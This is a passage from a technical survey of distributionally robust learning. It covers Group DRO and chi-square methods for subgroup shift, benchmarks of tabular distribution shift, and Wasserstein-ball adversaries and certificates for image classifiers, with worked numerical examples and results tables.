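Under standard training, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group, and Group DRO gained almost nothing at test time on CelebA and MultiNLI. Group DRO did better than the other method once a much stronger penalty on large parameters (10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds, 1,000 times on CelebA) kept the network from fitting all the training examples. Stopping training early had the same effect, and on MultiNLI it was the only one of the two changes that helped.

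Comparing Group DRO with ERM under the same regularization overstates Group DRO's advantage, because the regularization that helped it made ERM worse on rare groups. The gains were still large when Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% with ERM to 91.4% with Group DRO on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. On the two image datasets, sampling each group equally often, without an adversary, achieved more than 85% of the gain, reaching 88.0% and 83.3%. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did worse than ERM, at 64.8%, apparently because it overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. An adversary that weights groups by their losses shifts weight to other groups once the rare group's loss is low.

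### Leaving some loss to reweight

The interpolation argument of Zhai and colleagues predicts the CelebA result. They argue that when a model can fit every training point, the weights on those points stop affecting the parameters it converges to. They illustrated this with a 784-parameter linear model and six images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. ERM, fixed group weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

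The Waterbirds results fit the argument less well. Group DRO led by 17 points there even under standard training, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in that setting. This lead doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the limit of endless training, because a model can reach perfect training accuracy while some loss remains. But it does show that the theorem is a poor guide to how much reweighting achieves before that limit.

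Strong penalties and early stopping help because they keep training loss above zero, so the adversary can still give more weight to groups with higher loss. Sagawa and colleagues also added C/√n to the loss of each group of n examples, where C is a tunable constant, because small groups overfit more. Under the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but cut average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

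Another remedy is to keep a network's learned features and retrain only its last layer, which has too few parameters to fit every example in a large dataset. Levy and colleagues took this approach in their digit and ImageNet experiments, training linear classifiers on pretrained features, and reweighting did change their models.

### Groups that nobody recorded

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so it protects against a misleading cue only if somebody has noticed the cue. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues had already tried to protect groups without knowing who belonged to them. They assumed only that every group makes up at least a share α of the data, and minimized the worst-case loss over a chi-square ball of radius (1/α − 1)². This worst-case loss is an upper bound on each group's mean loss.

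The bound can be loose. For α = 0.2 the radius is 16, although a group that makes up a fifth of the data can't have a chi-square divergence above 4 from the whole. Hashimoto and colleagues add that the bound is tightest when everyone in a group has the same loss. It is loosest when a group that does well on average contains a small tail of very high losses, because training then concentrates on that tail even though the group needs no help.

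They were mainly interested in services that lose the users they serve badly and then retrain on those who remain. In a simulation, two groups began at equal size and with equally good service. Under ERM, small random differences grew, and in most runs accuracy for the group that fell behind collapsed after about 300 rounds. DRO kept it at about 80%. They also built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard-American English. Crowd workers completed 1,000 assignments in which they retyped tweets with one of the systems and rated it, and these ratings were used to project the effect of repeated retraining. Compared with ERM, DRO raised median satisfaction on the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers willing to keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. The figures for Standard-American English fell slightly. The workers'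 comments suggest that they cared more about completing slang than common words, so part of the gain may come from a mismatch between the training loss and what users like.

Hashimoto and colleagues warn that high-loss examples planted by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group. DRO would then give more weight to the records that an adversary adds to the training data.

### The record on tabular data

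In most of these experiments, the researchers knew or had chosen which groups would suffer. The evidence from natural shifts is less encouraging. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues built WhyShift, a benchmark drawn from census and traffic records. They trained models on data from one state, city or year and tested them on data from another. To find out why accuracy fell, they compared accuracy in the two settings on a hypothetical population of inputs common in both. Any drop there comes from a Y|X shift, and the rest from covariate shift.

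The table gives results for six natural shifts and one artificial shift that changes only the age mix. The last column shows how well accuracy on the source distribution predicts accuracy on the shifted distribution, across 22 methods with many settings each.

| Task and shift | Accuracy drop (points) | Share due to Y\|X shift | R² of home and away accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
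| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Y|X shift, a change in how the outcome depends on the features, caused over half of the drop in 87.2% of the 169 pairs of places or times where performance fell by more than 8 points. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the cause. Two people of the same age, education and occupation have different chances of earning $50,000 in California and in Puerto Rico, and a model without location as an input can't be right about both, however its training data are weighted. Liu and colleagues found that a small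 amount of validation data from the new place helps a good deal.

The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark to 8 datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Li and colleagues cite the paper as a 2026 article in *Management Science*. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. Performance depended more on the type of model and how the researchers selected its settings than on the ambiguity set or its radius.

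That makes other comparisons harder to interpret. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on 15 tasks. A well-tuned tree ensemble lost as little as 1.25 points of accuracy when predicting income in a new region and as much as 34.5 points when predicting students' answers at new schools. The methods also included chi-square, CVaR and Group DRO, all applied to a basic neural network. If one of these models trails a tree ensemble, the cause may be the network rather than the robust objective.

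No method in TableShift consistently beat the ordinary baselines. Robust methods narrowed the accuracy gap between familiar and new data, but they were less accurate on familiar data. A narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement. A model that falls from 85% on familiar data to 80% on new data has a smaller gap than one that falls from 92% to 82%, but it is less accurate on both.

Gardner and colleagues also found that accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data fairly well, with a correlation of 0.81. WhyShift, by Liu and colleagues, suggests that it predicts less well when the shift is mostly a change in Y|X. The results may differ partly because Gardner and colleagues fitted one line to all 15 tasks, so some of the correlation reflects easy tasks being easy on both familiar and new data. Liu and colleagues fitted a separate line for each shift.

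DRO did better in more recent work, at least by a different measure. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, started from TabPFN-3, a pretrained network that reads a labeled table and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. They had no group labels, so they clustered the network's internal representations within each outcome class and ran Group DRO on the clusters. They trained only 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the network), which control how much attention each labeled row gets when the network predicts a new row's label. The table compares the result with two tree ensembles and with GEORGE, an older method that also runs Group DRO on clusters. The mean gives every group equal weight.

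| Accuracy (%) | Five benchmarks, mean | Five benchmarks, worst group | Income in a new state, mean | Income in a new state, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (trees) | 72.88 | 46.03 | 78.15 | 64.33 |
| CatBoost (trees) | 72.75 | 45.95 | 77.98 | 64.06 |
| TabPFN-3, unchanged | 73.75 | 47.94 | 78.15 | 64.17 |
| GEORGE | 72.69 | 62.89 | 73.56 | 62.86 |
| TabPFN-3 with Group DRO | 79.31 | 72.57 | 78.54 | 68.32 |

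The improvement on the five benchmarks came from the objective, since training the same 8,320 parameters with ERM gave a worst-group accuracy of only 47.34%. Applying Group DRO to the whole network gave 68.98% and took ten times as long, which supports retraining only a small part of the network near the output.

These results are compatible with WhyShift because Kim and colleagues measured performance on the worst group, which is what Group DRO optimizes, while a natural target population is a mixture of groups. Their groups also combine an attribute with the outcome. Since they cluster within each outcome class, some of the gain may come from giving the rarer outcome more weight. The gain was not universal, as worst-group accuracy for income prediction within Massachusetts fell from 77.02% to 70.93%.

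### Natural shifts and chosen ones

If groups keep their internal makeup and only their shares change, from π to π′, Kim and colleagues show that the risk of a fixed model changes by

$$R_{\pi'}-R_{\pi}=d_{TV}(\pi',\pi)\cdot(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\cdot A,\qquad -1\le A\le 1$$

Here d_TV is the share of traffic that moves between groups, and R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest group risks. The alignment A is positive if traffic moves toward riskier groups. Suppose four groups of equal size have error rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%, and a fifth of the traffic moves. If it happens to move from the 10% group to the 5% group, the overall error rate falls by 1 point. An attacker would move it from the 2% group to the 30% group, which makes A equal to 1 and raises the error rate by 5.6 points.

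There is no reason to expect natural shifts to be so well aligned. Li and colleagues make the same point about DRO in general, using a simulated stocking problem with two products, one of which is much more expensive to run out of. The robust seller orders more of that product, which helps when demand for it rises but can cost more than ERM when demand rises mainly for the other. A benchmark of natural shifts averages over both kinds of case, so a tie with ERM on it is weak evidence about how DRO performs against an opponent who looks for the worst case.

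The main cause of failure in WhyShift, a change in how labels depend on inputs, may matter less against many attackers. Rewording a harmful request changes the input but doesn't make the request harmless, so the right label stays the same. People who game a classifier are an exception, since they can change how their recorded inputs relate to the right label.

Failures of training, by contrast, do carry over to adversarial shifts. The standard CelebA model was right on only 41.1% of its worst group, and an attacker who can choose the group will find that weakness whatever caused it. Worst-group accuracy is the right measure against an opponent who can choose only the group, but real attackers can usually choose the example as well. The best Waterbirds model is right on 91.4% of its worst group, and an attacker can keep submitting images from the other 8.6%, or alter one of the rest until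 the model gets it wrong.

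## Moving the training data: Wasserstein balls

The adversary in a *Wasserstein ball* moves examples instead of changing how often they occur, so it can produce altered images, which reweighting examples or groups cannot do. It may turn a training example into any other possible input, as long as the average transport cost stays within the ball's radius.

### The cost of reshaping a distribution

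The developer first chooses a *transport cost* c(z, z₀), which measures how much an example z₀ must change to become z. It is never negative, and is zero if nothing changes. For images, a natural choice is the Euclidean distance between the two images' pixel values.

To turn the nominal distribution P into another distribution Q, the adversary needs a plan for where the probability at each point should go. Such a plan is a *coupling*, a joint distribution of pairs (Z, Z₀) in which Z₀ follows P and Z follows Q. Kuhn and colleagues compare P and Q to two piles of sand, and a coupling to instructions for moving sand until one pile has the shape of the other. The cheapest plan π defines the distance:

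$$W_c(Q,P)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[c(Z,Z_0)\right]$$

If c is the p-th power of an ordinary distance, the p-th root of W_c is the *p-Wasserstein distance*, and its balls are type-p balls. Suppose P puts half its probability at 0 and half at 1 on a line, and Q puts half at 1 and half at 2. One plan moves the half at 0 to 2 and leaves the half at 1 in place. Another moves both halves one step to the right. Both plans cost 1 if the cost is distance, but if it is squared distance, the first costs 2 and the second still costs 1, so a higher p favors many short moves over a few long ones.

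A Wasserstein ball around the training sample includes distributions with unseen inputs because Wasserstein distance depends on how far examples move, not on whether the results appear in the sample. Moving every training image by a distance of 0.01, for example, gives a distribution within 0.01 of the original in type-1 Wasserstein distance. Unlike an f-divergence ball, a Wasserstein ball can therefore contain a population with examples missing from the sample, if the radius is large enough for the amount of data.

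### A price on distance

The robust risk is now a maximum over every distribution the adversary can reach. Shafiee and colleagues note that no known efficient algorithm can check, in general, whether a given distribution lies in the ball. The trainer doesn't need to check, because a dual form again replaces the search over distributions.

Choosing Q in the ball amounts to choosing a coupling whose average cost is at most ρ. Put a price γ ≥ 0 on the cost and add the value of any unspent budget to the expected loss:

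$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;Z)]+\gamma\left(\rho-\mathbb{E}[c(Z,Z_0)]\right)=\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta;Z)-\gamma c(Z,Z_0)\right]$$

As with f-divergence balls, the maximum of this expression over all plans, within the budget or not, is an upper bound on the robust risk. On the right side, each z₀ can have its own best destination regardless of where the others go, so the maximum is easy to write down, and the best price makes the bound exact:

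$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\left\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_P\left[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z_0)\right]\right\},\qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_z\left\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)\right\}$$

Shafiee and colleagues state this equality under mild continuity conditions, for costs that may be infinite. The expression to minimize is convex in its single unknown, γ. Computing φ is difficult because it requires a search over all possible inputs for each example.

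The adversary moves each example to the point that maximizes the loss minus a penalty for the move, weighted by γ. It leaves an example in place if moving it would hardly change the loss. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, describe this as dividing a transport budget among the examples. With a share bᵢ, the adversary can achieve an expected loss of at most Vᵢ(bᵢ) on training example i. It maximizes the average Vᵢ(bᵢ) while keeping the average bᵢ within ρ. A higher γ reduces the total budget used, so they find the right γ by bisection.

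If the loss is the maximum of several concave functions of the input, then for N training examples some worst-case distribution has at most N + 1 points. So in that distribution, at most one example splits between two destinations, and every other example moves as a whole or stays put.

### Training on the moved examples

For a neural network, solving the adversary's problem at a prescribed radius is out of reach. Sinha and colleagues fix γ in advance instead and accept whatever radius results. Their algorithm minimizes the average of φ over the training data:

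1. Draw a training example z₀.
2. Starting from z₀, take gradient steps in z that increase ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀). (They used 15 steps.)
3. Take a gradient step in θ that lowers the loss on the moved example.
4. Repeat with another example.

By Danskin's theorem, the third step follows the true gradient of φ if there is only one best destination and the second step finds it. In a simple implementation, training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other kinds of adversarial training.

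Whether the second step succeeds depends on γ. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the input, so that the loss curves upward at a rate of at most L. With a cost such as half the squared Euclidean distance, γ times the cost curves upward at a rate of γ. If γ exceeds L, the loss minus γ times the cost curves downward everywhere at a rate of at least γ − L. Such a function is called *strongly concave*. It has one peak, and gradient ascent converges to it at a geometric rate. Sinha and colleagues prove that the whole algorithm then approaches a stationary point as fast as ordinary stochastic training, apart from a fixed error if the inner ascent stops early.

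Take the loss z²/2 for a single number z, with transport cost (z − z₀)²/2, so that L = 1. With γ = 5 the adversary moves z₀ to 1.25z₀, and with γ = 2 it moves it to 2z₀. At γ = 1 or below, moving a nonzero example farther outward always raises the loss by more than the penalty, so there is no best destination. A large γ makes the adversary's problem easy by keeping the moves short, so the guarantee covers only what Sinha and colleagues call small to moderate amounts of robustness, and at lower values of γ the method becomes a heuristic.

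Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) don't have this guarantee for any γ. A ReLU outputs max(0, x), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink at zero, and no finite L exists. Suppose the loss rises in both directions from zero, with a steepness of 1 to the right and 3 to the left. Starting just to the right of zero, gradient ascent climbs to a nearby peak and misses one on the left that is up to nine times as high. Raising γ brings both peaks closer to zero, but some examples will still be close enough to the kink for this to happen. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard, and recommend smoother units such as exponential linear units (ELUs).

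They trained small networks with ELU and ReLU activations to tell points near the center of a plane from points farther out. The ELU network learned a boundary as symmetric as the data, while the ReLU network's boundary remained uneven. On handwritten digits, an ELU network's penalized loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, the inner ascent could still have missed the worst case.

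Fixing the penalty coefficient also makes the radius hard to control because, as Staib and Jegelka point out in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2017), no formula gives the coefficient for a desired radius. They store a budget for each training image and redistribute budget among the images in each batch. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, adjust the coefficient during training, lowering it when the average transport cost falls below ρ and raising it when the cost exceeds ρ. Adjusting the coefficient makes the examples share one budget, as they do in the original problem, whereas with a fixed coefficient each example's move depends on that example alone.

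### Computing the certificate

Any price gives an upper bound, so the trainer can also use the dual form to certify a finished model. If P₀ is the population behind the n training examples, Sinha and colleagues prove for bounded losses that, with high probability,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\varepsilon_n$$

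for all parameters, prices and radii at once. To compute the first two terms, the developer runs the inner ascent from every training example, averages the penalized losses and adds γρ. If ρ equals the average cost of those moves, these two terms are exactly the average loss on the moved examples, and the bound is tight apart from εₙ.

In the example with loss z²/2, let the training inputs have a mean square of 1, so the average loss is 0.5. With γ = 5, the moves have an average transport cost of 0.031 and raise the average loss to 0.78, which is the certificate for a radius of 0.031, leaving out εₙ. For a radius of 0.0625, the developer can reuse the results of the same ascent to get 0.94, again without εₙ, which is slightly above the sample's true worst case of 0.92.

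The certificate is much less useful once it includes εₙ, the allowance for sampling error. This term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n but grows with the complexity of the model. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots. They suggest computing the first two terms on a set of test examples instead, which bounds the loss under attacks on those examples and needs no sampling term. Both versions are valid only if the inner ascent reaches the global maximum, because stopping at a lower peak makes the result too small.

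### A limit for each input or an average budget

*Pointwise adversarial training*, the usual defense for image classifiers, gives every input the same limit ε:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_P\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x',y)\right]$$

Staib and Jegelka proved that this pointwise problem is DRO over an infinity-Wasserstein ball, where a transport plan is measured by its longest move instead of its average cost. They also proved that for any finite p, the adversary in a type-p ball of radius ε is at least as strong. Moving every input by at most ε keeps the average within the budget, so this adversary can make any pointwise attack, and others. Bui and colleagues recover the pointwise problem with a cost that equals the distance up to ε and is infinite beyond it. If the budget is also ε, the permitted moves can never exceed it, so only the limit on each input matters.

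With an average budget, the adversary can allocate changes to the images where they are effective. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, describe an attacker who changes images near the decision boundary only slightly, uses the rest of the budget on images farther away, and leaves unchanged the images that the network already gets wrong.

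A linear classifier with a weight vector w of Euclidean norm 2 gives each input x the score ⟨w, x⟩, and the labels y are +1 or −1. Its *margin* on an example is y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the prediction is right. The *hinge loss* is max(0, 1 − margin). Seven of ten training examples have margin 4, and the others have margins 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Moving an input a distance d lowers its margin by up to 2d, so the last three lie 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45 from the decision boundary. The table gives the worst case for each measure separately, with a radius of 0.1 for every adversary.

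| Adversary | Average hinge loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0% |
| Infinity-Wasserstein (pointwise) | 0.16 | 0% |
| Type 2 | 0.21 | 14.9% |
| Type 1 | 0.30 | 30% |

The pointwise adversary can't push any example across the boundary. The type-1 adversary can move the ten examples a total distance of 1.0, which is exactly enough to carry the three nearest ones across. It can raise the hinge loss just as much by moving a single low-margin example a distance of 1.0, which adds 2.0 to that example's loss and 0.2 to the average.

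A change of 1.0 is ten times the radius and might be obvious in an image. If the attacker has to keep the change from being noticed, a limit on each input describes the threat better. A type-1 guarantee also covers this attacker, but the developer has to give something up to protect against attacks that would be easy to spot.

In *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) analyze the error rate in general. The adversary moves the example nearest the boundary first, then the next nearest, and may move only part of the last one's probability. For a small enough radius ρ, the worst-case error rate is the ordinary one plus ρ/m, where m is the smallest distance from any correctly classified example to the boundary. Among the classifiers with the fewest training errors, training therefore picks the one with the largest m. For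 larger radii, it maximizes the average distance over some fraction of the nearest examples, which is CVaR applied to distances.

An adversary that moves examples responds to those that are barely classified correctly as well as to errors. This is an important advantage over f-divergence balls, whose adversary responds only to the number of errors. For linear classifiers, Ho-Nguyen and Wright turn the problem into minimizing a *ramp loss*, a hinge loss with a cap, plus a penalty on the weights. The cap means a badly misclassified example counts no more than any other error. In their tests with mislabeled points, this model was more robust than one trained with the hinge loss.

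### When robustness is a penalty on the weights

The dual form explains why the type-1 adversary adds exactly 0.2 to the hinge loss in the example. Moving an input raises its loss by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the penalty per unit of distance is below 2, the adversary can increase the loss minus the penalty without limit by moving inputs farther, so φ is infinite. If the penalty is 2 or more, moving an input never raises its loss by more than the penalty, so φ is the ordinary loss. The smallest penalty that keeps φ finite is therefore 2, and the robust risk is 0.1 × 2 plus the ordinary average loss of 0.1.

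The same argument works for any weights, and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, prove the general result. For hinge and logistic losses, with a linear score, unrestricted inputs and labels that the adversary can't change,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\rho\,\|w\|_*$$

Here ‖w‖∗ is the *dual norm*, the largest change in the score that a move of length 1 can cause. For Euclidean distance, the dual norm is the Euclidean norm of the weights. If a move's length is instead the largest change in any one feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. This is the penalty used in the lasso, a method for fitting models with few nonzero weights. Statisticians had long added such penalties to prevent overfitting, so for these models they were in effect already training against a Wasserstein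 adversary. The more common squared penalty isn't an exact match, but for the hinge loss with Euclidean distance, each radius has a squared penalty that gives the same solution.

The equality holds even if every example is far from the boundary, but the adversary can then approach the worst case only by moving a tiny share of the probability very far. Suppose all ten examples have margin 4. Moving 0.1% of the probability a distance of 100 raises the average loss by 0.197. Moving a smaller share farther brings the increase closer to 0.2, but no distribution in the ball reaches it. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that when no linear classifier fits the data with zero hinge loss, moving whole examples within the average budget is enough to reach the worst case. Where inputs have a limited range, as pixel values do, extreme moves are impossible and the penalty may overstate the risk.

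For other models, the penalty usually gives only an upper bound. Kuhn and colleagues show that if the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, the type-1 robust risk is at most the ordinary risk plus ρK. For a neural network, K depends on where the loss is steepest in the input space, which may be far from any realistic input.

The equality also fails when the type of ball changes. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) shows that for higher types, the robust problem reduces to the same norm penalty only if the loss is linear or an absolute value. The type-2 adversary in the table adds 0.1 × 2 × √0.3 ≈ 0.11 to the hinge loss, where 0.3 is the share of examples with a positive loss. So the penalty depends on the data as well as the weights.

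Bai and colleagues use an approximation that applies to neural networks. For a type-p ball with p > 1 and small radius ρ,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \approx\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\rho\left(\mathbb{E}_P\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*^{\,q}\right)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The penalty now depends on how steeply the loss rises around the actual examples. For a pointwise limit it is the mean steepness, and for type 2 it is the root mean square, which gives more weight to the steepest examples. The type-2 adversary moves each example in proportion to its steepness, while the pointwise one moves them all equally far. Bai and colleagues built attacks from this formula, and *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) builds training methods from it. The formula relies on the slope at the original input, so it becomes less reliable as the radius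 grows.

### Writing the threat into the cost

The radius sets how much the adversary can spend, and the transport cost sets what it can buy. For attacks that leave the correct label unchanged, Sinha and colleagues and Bai and colleagues set an infinite cost for changing a label:

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=c_x(x,x')+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\ne y'\}$$

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues object that an infinite cost amounts to assuming every recorded label is correct, which they consider unrealistic in most applications. With a finite cost, the adversary can also flip labels. If a flip costs 1 in the hinge example, reversing the label of one margin-4 example uses the whole budget of 0.1 and raises its loss from 0 to 5. The average loss then increases from 0.10 to 0.60, compared with 0.30 when labels can't change. Training against label flips discourages confident classifications, which helps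 if the data contain mislabeled records but is wasteful if attackers can alter only inputs.

Infinite costs can also keep features fixed. Sinha and colleagues suggest them for an attacker who can change only a small region of an image. Shafiee and colleagues give each example its own set of permitted destinations and assign an infinite cost to moving it outside that set. Suppose the weights in the hinge example are 1.2 and 1.6, which gives the norm of 2, and the attacker can change only the first feature. The type-1 penalty then falls from 0.20 to 0.12 and no longer shrinks the second weight.

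Finite costs can reflect how features differ. Chen and colleagues mention a squared distance that accounts for the features' scales and correlations, so a large change in a feature that varies a lot need not cost more than a small change in a stable one. For text, finding a distance that matches differences in meaning is much harder. If a developer assigns an infinite cost to changing a feature and an attacker finds a way to change that feature, the deployment distribution can fall outside the ball no matter how large the radius is.

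## Wasserstein-trained image classifiers under attack

Accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper limit on a classifier's worst-case accuracy, since a better attack may lower it further. A proved bound gives a lower limit. Researchers have published many measurements for Wasserstein-trained neural networks, but most of the proved bounds are very loose or hold only for very small changes.

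### Handwritten digits in 2017

Sinha and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that are very easy to classify by today's standards. They compared it with training the same network by ERM and by three pointwise methods. To make the comparison fair, they set the pointwise methods' perturbation limit to the root-mean-square distance their own adversary had moved the training images.

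All five networks classified at least 99% of the unaltered test images correctly, so training for this level of robustness barely reduced accuracy on those images. Sinha and colleagues then attacked the test images with *projected gradient ascent*, which raises the loss in small steps while keeping each image within a fixed distance of the original. The four robust networks all did better than ERM, and the Wasserstein network did best. Sinha and colleagues plotted the error rates but did not list them, and they claim only that their method matches or outperforms pointwise training against imperceptible changes.

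The differences between the methods narrowed with a larger training budget. Compared with pointwise methods that limited the largest change to any pixel, the Wasserstein network did better on unaltered images and under small attacks, but worse under large ones. This may be partly because its training cost was based on Euclidean distance, but the trends were similar when Sinha and colleagues retrained it with a cost based on the largest pixel change.

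They also computed their certificate for the network, leaving out the sampling term. It bounds the loss and therefore the error rate, because a misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. A certified loss of 0.1, for example, would mean an error rate of at most about 14%. With the larger training budget, the adversary's problem was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the images, so the computed value might be too low.

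### One budget for the whole test set

In 2023, Bai and colleagues pointed out that several papers had used Wasserstein adversaries to justify their training methods but tested the models only with pointwise attacks. Bai and colleagues instead used a distributional attack based on the sensitivity formula in the previous section. They attacked networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models that resist pointwise attacks, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are small color photographs in ten classes.

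One of the budgets was 8/255, on a scale where color values run from 0 to 1. A pointwise attacker can change each color value by at most this much. For a type-2 attacker, the budget limits the root mean square, across images, of the largest color-value change in each image.

Average accuracy was 57.7% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong pointwise attacks, and 45.5% under the distributional attack. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the figures were 75.8% and 61.7%. With two standard loss functions, the distributional attack at 8/255 left average accuracy at 61.3% and 79.0%, higher than under AutoAttack, even though a type-2 adversary can do everything a pointwise one can. The attack was using part of its budget on images that the networks already misclassified, so Bai and colleagues switched to a loss that ignores them.

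Pointwise accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy under the distributional attack. Two large networks of the same design had pointwise accuracies of 65.9% and 66.1%. Under the distributional attack, accuracy fell to 50.6% for the one trained with extra photographs and to 59.3% for the one trained with 100 million generated images.

Bai and colleagues also derived a quick estimate of worst-case accuracy that requires no attack. Let A be the ordinary accuracy, A_δ the worst-case accuracy at radius δ, V(δ) the robust risk and W the mean loss on misclassified images. Then

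$$\frac{A_\delta}{A}\ \ge\ \frac{W-V(\delta)}{W-V(0)}+o(\delta)$$

where o(δ) is an error that becomes negligible relative to δ as δ shrinks. If a network is 90% accurate with a mean loss of 0.5, its mean loss on errors is 2.0 and the robust risk is 0.8, the ratio is 0.8 and worst-case accuracy is at least about 72%. The estimate takes about a second for 100 images, compared with 3 to 40 minutes for AutoAttack. But the proof covers only the limit of small δ. At 8/255, the supposed lower bound for some networks was higher than their accuracy under AutoAttack, which is impossible for a true lower bound.

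### Retraining networks that already resist attacks

In *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks*, the same four researchers used their attack for training. They started from five RobustBench networks and trained each for at most 20 more epochs (passes through the data), using only original CIFAR-10 images. The training loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty for predictions that change under attack. An existing method, TRADES, computes this penalty with a pointwise attack, but they used a type-2 attack with a budget of 8/255 instead.

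A type-2 budget covers the whole training set, which makes it awkward to apply when training uses small batches. They therefore estimated the average steepness of the loss from a random tenth of the data and gave each batch a budget proportional to the steepness of the loss on that batch. The table shows accuracy before and after the extra training.

| Original training | Unaltered images (%) | Pointwise attack (%) | Distributional attack (%) |
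|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, 100 epochs | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 only, 115 epochs | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Extra photographs, 400 epochs | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| 20 million generated images, 200 epochs | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| 20 million generated images, 2,400 epochs | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

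The two networks trained only on CIFAR-10 gained 7.5 and 9.7 points against the distributional attack and also improved against the pointwise attack. The other three gained 1.2 to 4.9 points against the distributional attack but lost accuracy on unaltered images and on images under pointwise attack. A developer who cares mainly about attackers with a fixed limit per image would have done better not to apply the training to those three.

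None of these figures is a proved bound, and the attacks were fairly weak, with 20 steps each. In 2023, Bai and colleagues measured 48.5% for the network with extra photographs, using 50 steps of their distributional attack. That is 2.5 points below the starting figure in the table, a larger difference than the 1.2 points gained by retraining. The table also shows the best of eight training settings for each network, and the retraining was not compared with 20 more epochs of pointwise training, which might have produced some of the same improvement.

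### Tighter bounds and stronger attacks

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) worked on both the bound and the attack in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*. The earlier type-1 bound, which adds ρ times the loss's steepest slope K to the ordinary risk, can be too pessimistic even in one dimension. Suppose the loss has slope 1 between 0 and 1 and slope ½ beyond, and the only training example is at 2. K is 1, but the adversary can raise the loss by only ½ per unit of distance, because moving toward the steep part lowers the loss.

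A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and within each region D its output scores are a linear function of the input with matrix J_D. For Euclidean distance, Le and colleagues use

$$K=\sqrt2\,\max_D\|J_D\|$$

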